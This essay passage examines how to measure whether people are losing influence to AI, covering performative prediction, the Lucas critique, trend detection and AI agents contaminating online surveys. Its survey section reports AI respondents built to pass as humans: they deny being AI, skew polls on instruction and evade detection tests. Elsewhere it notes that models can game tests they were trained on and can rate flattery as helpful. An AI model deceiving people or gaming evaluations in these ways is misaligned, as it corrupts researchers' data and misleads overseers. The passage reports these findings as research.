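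Kulveit and colleagues take the second view. They would count even their milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable, as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources toward goals they had chosen. They also warn that strong economic growth could hide the loss.

People who care only about welfare have a reason to track human influence over the economy, even if they think most people have little say now and live well enough. Welfare indicators would look fine as long as the economy served people. If it stopped, people would need influence to correct it, and by then they might have none. People who care only about welfare and people who value influence for its own sake can therefore use the same indicator while disagreeing about how large a decline to accept. Germany's environment agency handled a similar dispute about future generations by publishing two values for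 a tonne of carbon dioxide. Ozone scientists never had this problem, because people wanted the ozone layer for its protection and hardly anyone valued it for its own sake.

### The Lucas critique

Reflexivity is the tendency of people to change their behavior when someone measures, models or predicts it. One resulting problem, described by Campbell's law, is that a measure becomes less reliable when it is used as a target. Lucas pointed out another in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). An economic model can fit the past well and still fail to predict the effect of a new policy, because the policy changes people's expectations and therefore their behavior.

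One of his examples was a tax credit for buying machinery. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15 percent of its value each year, and the buyer could earn 14 percent on the money elsewhere. Owning the machine for a year costs $29. A permanent 10 percent credit lowers the price of machines by a tenth this year and every year after, so the yearly cost falls by $2.90.

A credit that lasts only this year saves a company much more on a machine bought now than a permanent credit would. The company pays $90 and gives up $12.60 in earnings, but next year, when new machines cost $100 again, its machine is worth $85. Owning the machine for the year therefore costs $17.60, which is $11.40 less than usual. A model that treats every credit as permanent would underestimate the rush to buy by a factor of about four. Lucas calculated a factor of 4.5 for a credit that was on for an average of one year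 and off for an average of five.

A law on AI could have the same effect on a forecast. Suppose economists find that agencies with more human reviewers correct more of AI's mistakes, and legislators respond by requiring a human reviewer for every decision. Agencies that never wanted reviewers might hire people who approve decisions without checking them. The number of reviewers would rise, but it would no longer predict how many mistakes are corrected.

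Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, replied that the size of this problem is an empirical question. They tested whether equations for inflation and output stayed stable when the Federal Reserve changed its policy, as it did in October 1979. Some newer models, built around people's expectations to meet Lucas's objection, appeared less stable than simpler models based on past data. A major new policy is thus a good reason to retest a model, but economists need not assume it has failed.

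### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and give the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it expects her to default. The higher rate makes her more likely to default.

Their simplest model shows why this is hard to notice. With numbers added, suppose the actual default rate in a group of risky borrowers depends on the bank's prediction as follows:

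$$\text{actual}=0.70+0.2\,(\text{predicted}-0.50)$$

Suppose the bank predicts that 70 percent of borrowers will default and sets interest rates accordingly, and 74 percent default. It retrains its model on the new data and predicts 74 percent, and 74.8 percent default. The process settles at 75 percent, where prediction and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. The bank now sees no error, although its predictions account for 5 of the 75 percentage points.

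Aiming for accuracy can make the distortion worse. To minimize its average squared error, the bank should predict an 83 percent default rate. Only about 77 percent of borrowers then default, but the error is still smallest because the higher interest rates make borrowers easier to predict. An AI system that forecasts what voters want could likewise become more accurate by making their opinions more uniform, so its accuracy would not show that voters had formed those opinions freely.

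Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles under certain mathematical conditions, chiefly that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Otherwise, it may never settle. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, showed that suitably adjusted retraining can settle even when the model's influence is very strong, as long as part of the pattern in the data does not depend on the model. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review with the same main title, AI models that train on their own output also settle if the share of generated data is small enough. But as the bank example shows, a model that has settled may still be changing the people it describes.

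The bank could detect its influence by charging a few randomly chosen borrowers a standard rate and seeing how many default. A company could similarly withhold AI recommendations from randomly chosen users. This works for effects that reach people one at a time, but it would miss a change in what everyone talks about.

Some forecasts prevent the outcome they predict. Jedlička notes that predicting a technological singularity could mobilize people to stop it. A forecast of disempowerment might lead to laws that avert it, and the forecast would then seem wrong. Climate scientists deal with this by publishing separate projections for different policies, so a change of policy does not make the projections wrong.

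### AI agents in online surveys

AI can now answer online surveys, which may make it harder to use them to find out whether people feel they are losing influence. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent built to show how well it could pass for a person. Westwood gave it a prompt of about 500 words and a made-up identity, including age, education, income and home state. It kept a record of its earlier answers, took a plausible time to read, moved the mouse and typed with occasional mistakes.

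Westwood's AI respondent passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was an AI model, it typed 17 every time. The best sign that it wasn't human was that it named 74.8 percent of state capitals correctly, but even this varied with its assigned education, from 30 percent without a high school diploma to 95.5 percent with a postgraduate degree. Westwood also showed that someone could instruct it to skew a poll. Even without such instructions, it could infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it.

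In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues objected that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity for months on a platform that checks accounts and looks for coordinated activity. One of them works for such a platform, Prolific, and another used to advise it. Prolific also paid for a study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16 percent of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders could not verify these results because Prolific had not let them use its detection software.

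The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that caught many AI agents and very few people. These tests detected signs such as unnaturally even typing, knowledge that hardly anyone has, and obedience to instructions hidden from human readers. Among the in-person participants, 2.4 percent failed at least one test. Online, the share ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text.

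The suspicious responses also changed the result when Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Removing the suspicious responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average of about 0.85.

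Zhang and colleagues found the cost of evading detection somewhat reassuring. An agent whose designer knew all the tests was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. However, in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran three freely available models on their own computer, where completing a survey cost only the electricity. These agents passed most checks and sometimes did better than commercial ones, although nobody had tuned them to escape detection. The most reliable way to detect them was through their written answers.

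Researchers can still detect some AI survey responses. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that agents with a consistent made-up identity could reduce existing text detectors to little better than chance, but left other traces in their behavior. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that browser agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people.

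Real people also use AI to help them answer surveys. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may not have been using AI, but if many were, the answers may not reflect people's own views.

Contamination distorts long-term trends the most, because it can grow over time. Suppose AI agents are 30 percentage points more likely than people to say that they feel in control of their lives. If the agents' share of responses rises from 2 to 12 percent, the survey will show a 3-point improvement even though no person has changed their mind. Researchers could catch this by running a small in-person survey alongside the large online one, much as ozone scientists check satellite readings against ground instruments. This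 would cost more, but survey researchers did most of their work offline until fairly recently.

### Dependence on companies and their models

AI companies control most of the data on how people use their models, an obstacle that ozone scientists never faced. This obstacle matters less for studying public institutions. A benefits agency, for example, has its own records of what the AI recommended and what the official decided. Legislators could require agencies to keep and release such records without needing anything from AI companies.

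AI testing is also not always independent of developers. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that the people who test AI often work under the same commercial pressures as those who build it. It adds that when developers use tests in training, a model can learn to do well on them without anyone working out how to cheat. Testers can limit this by keeping some tests secret from developers.

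Researchers increasingly use AI to measure AI's effects, as Sharma and colleagues did when they had a model rate conversations with Claude. But a model that flatters users instead of helping them may also rate flattery as helpful. The researchers checked a sample of the ratings against human ones, which is the right precaution but requires people who can still rate conversations themselves.

Human checkers are still useful for now. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking whether published social science results can be reproduced. Teams of people using AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI. As AI improves, a statistics office will be tempted to cut its human checkers, and after a few years it may have nobody left who can tell when the AI is wrong.

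### How long a trend takes to detect

Even a perfect indicator needs time to show a trend. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out roughly how many years of monthly data scientists need:

$$n=\left[\frac{3.3\,s}{|w|}\sqrt{\frac{1+f}{1-f}}\right]^{2/3}$$

Here $s$ is the typical size of the random month-to-month variation, $w$ is the trend, measured as change per year, and $f$ is the autocorrelation, meaning how closely one month's random variation resembles the previous month's. After $n$ years, scientists have a 90 percent chance of detecting the trend with 95 percent confidence.

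Suppose a city tracks the share of complaints that lead officials to change a decision. The share varies randomly by about 5 percentage points, and $f$ is 0.5.

| Fall per year | Years to detect | Total fall by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | About 15 | About 7 points |
| 5 points | About 3 | About 15 points |

A trend that moves ten times faster can be detected with confidence much sooner, but about twice as much influence has been lost by then. Researchers have fewer months of data to average out the noise, so the change must be larger to stand out. The formula also assumes a steady trend, but AI's effects may come in jumps.

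Changing the instrument makes a trend even slower to detect. If the readings jump by an unknown amount halfway through the record, detection takes roughly 50 percent longer, so 15 years would become about 22. Ignoring the jump is worse, because the jump can look like a trend or hide one. An index that uses an AI model to rate conversations risks such a jump whenever its makers switch to a newer model.

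Atmospheric scientists deal with a change of instrument by running the old and new ones side by side. Weatherhead and colleagues considered a ten-year record with the same autocorrelation and an instrument change in the middle. The change made the estimated trend about 1.8 times as uncertain, but a good comparison between the instruments reduced this to about 1.2 times. AI researchers can easily make the same comparison by keeping old transcripts and having both the old and new models rate them.

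Scientists discovered the ozone hole only after decades of readings, and governments still had time to act. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that a loss of human influence could become permanent, people may have to act on weaker evidence than ozone scientists had.

### Advantages of studying AI

One advantage of studying AI is that its use leaves digital records, often of every request and correction, so researchers can count thousands of events where a monthly survey would give them one noisy average. Halving the noise would shorten the 15-year wait in the complaints example to about 9 years. But more records reduce only the error from small samples, not the real ups and downs in how officials behave.

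Organizations also adopt AI at different times, so later adopters can temporarily serve as a comparison group for earlier ones. Suppose half of a country's benefits offices start using AI in January and the rest a year later. If successful appeals fall from 20 to 16 percent in the first group and from 20 to 19 percent in the second, AI probably accounts for about 3 points of the drop. The evidence is much stronger if the government chooses the first offices by lottery. Even then, the comparison misses spillovers that reach every office at once.

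AI also makes analysis less laborious. To find out how often public comments changed a city council's decisions, researchers once had to read the minutes themselves, which limited them to a few cities and years. They can now use a language model to analyze the minutes of hundreds of councils, with people checking a sample of its results. Many councils have minutes going back decades, so researchers could still reconstruct how much influence residents had before AI arrived.
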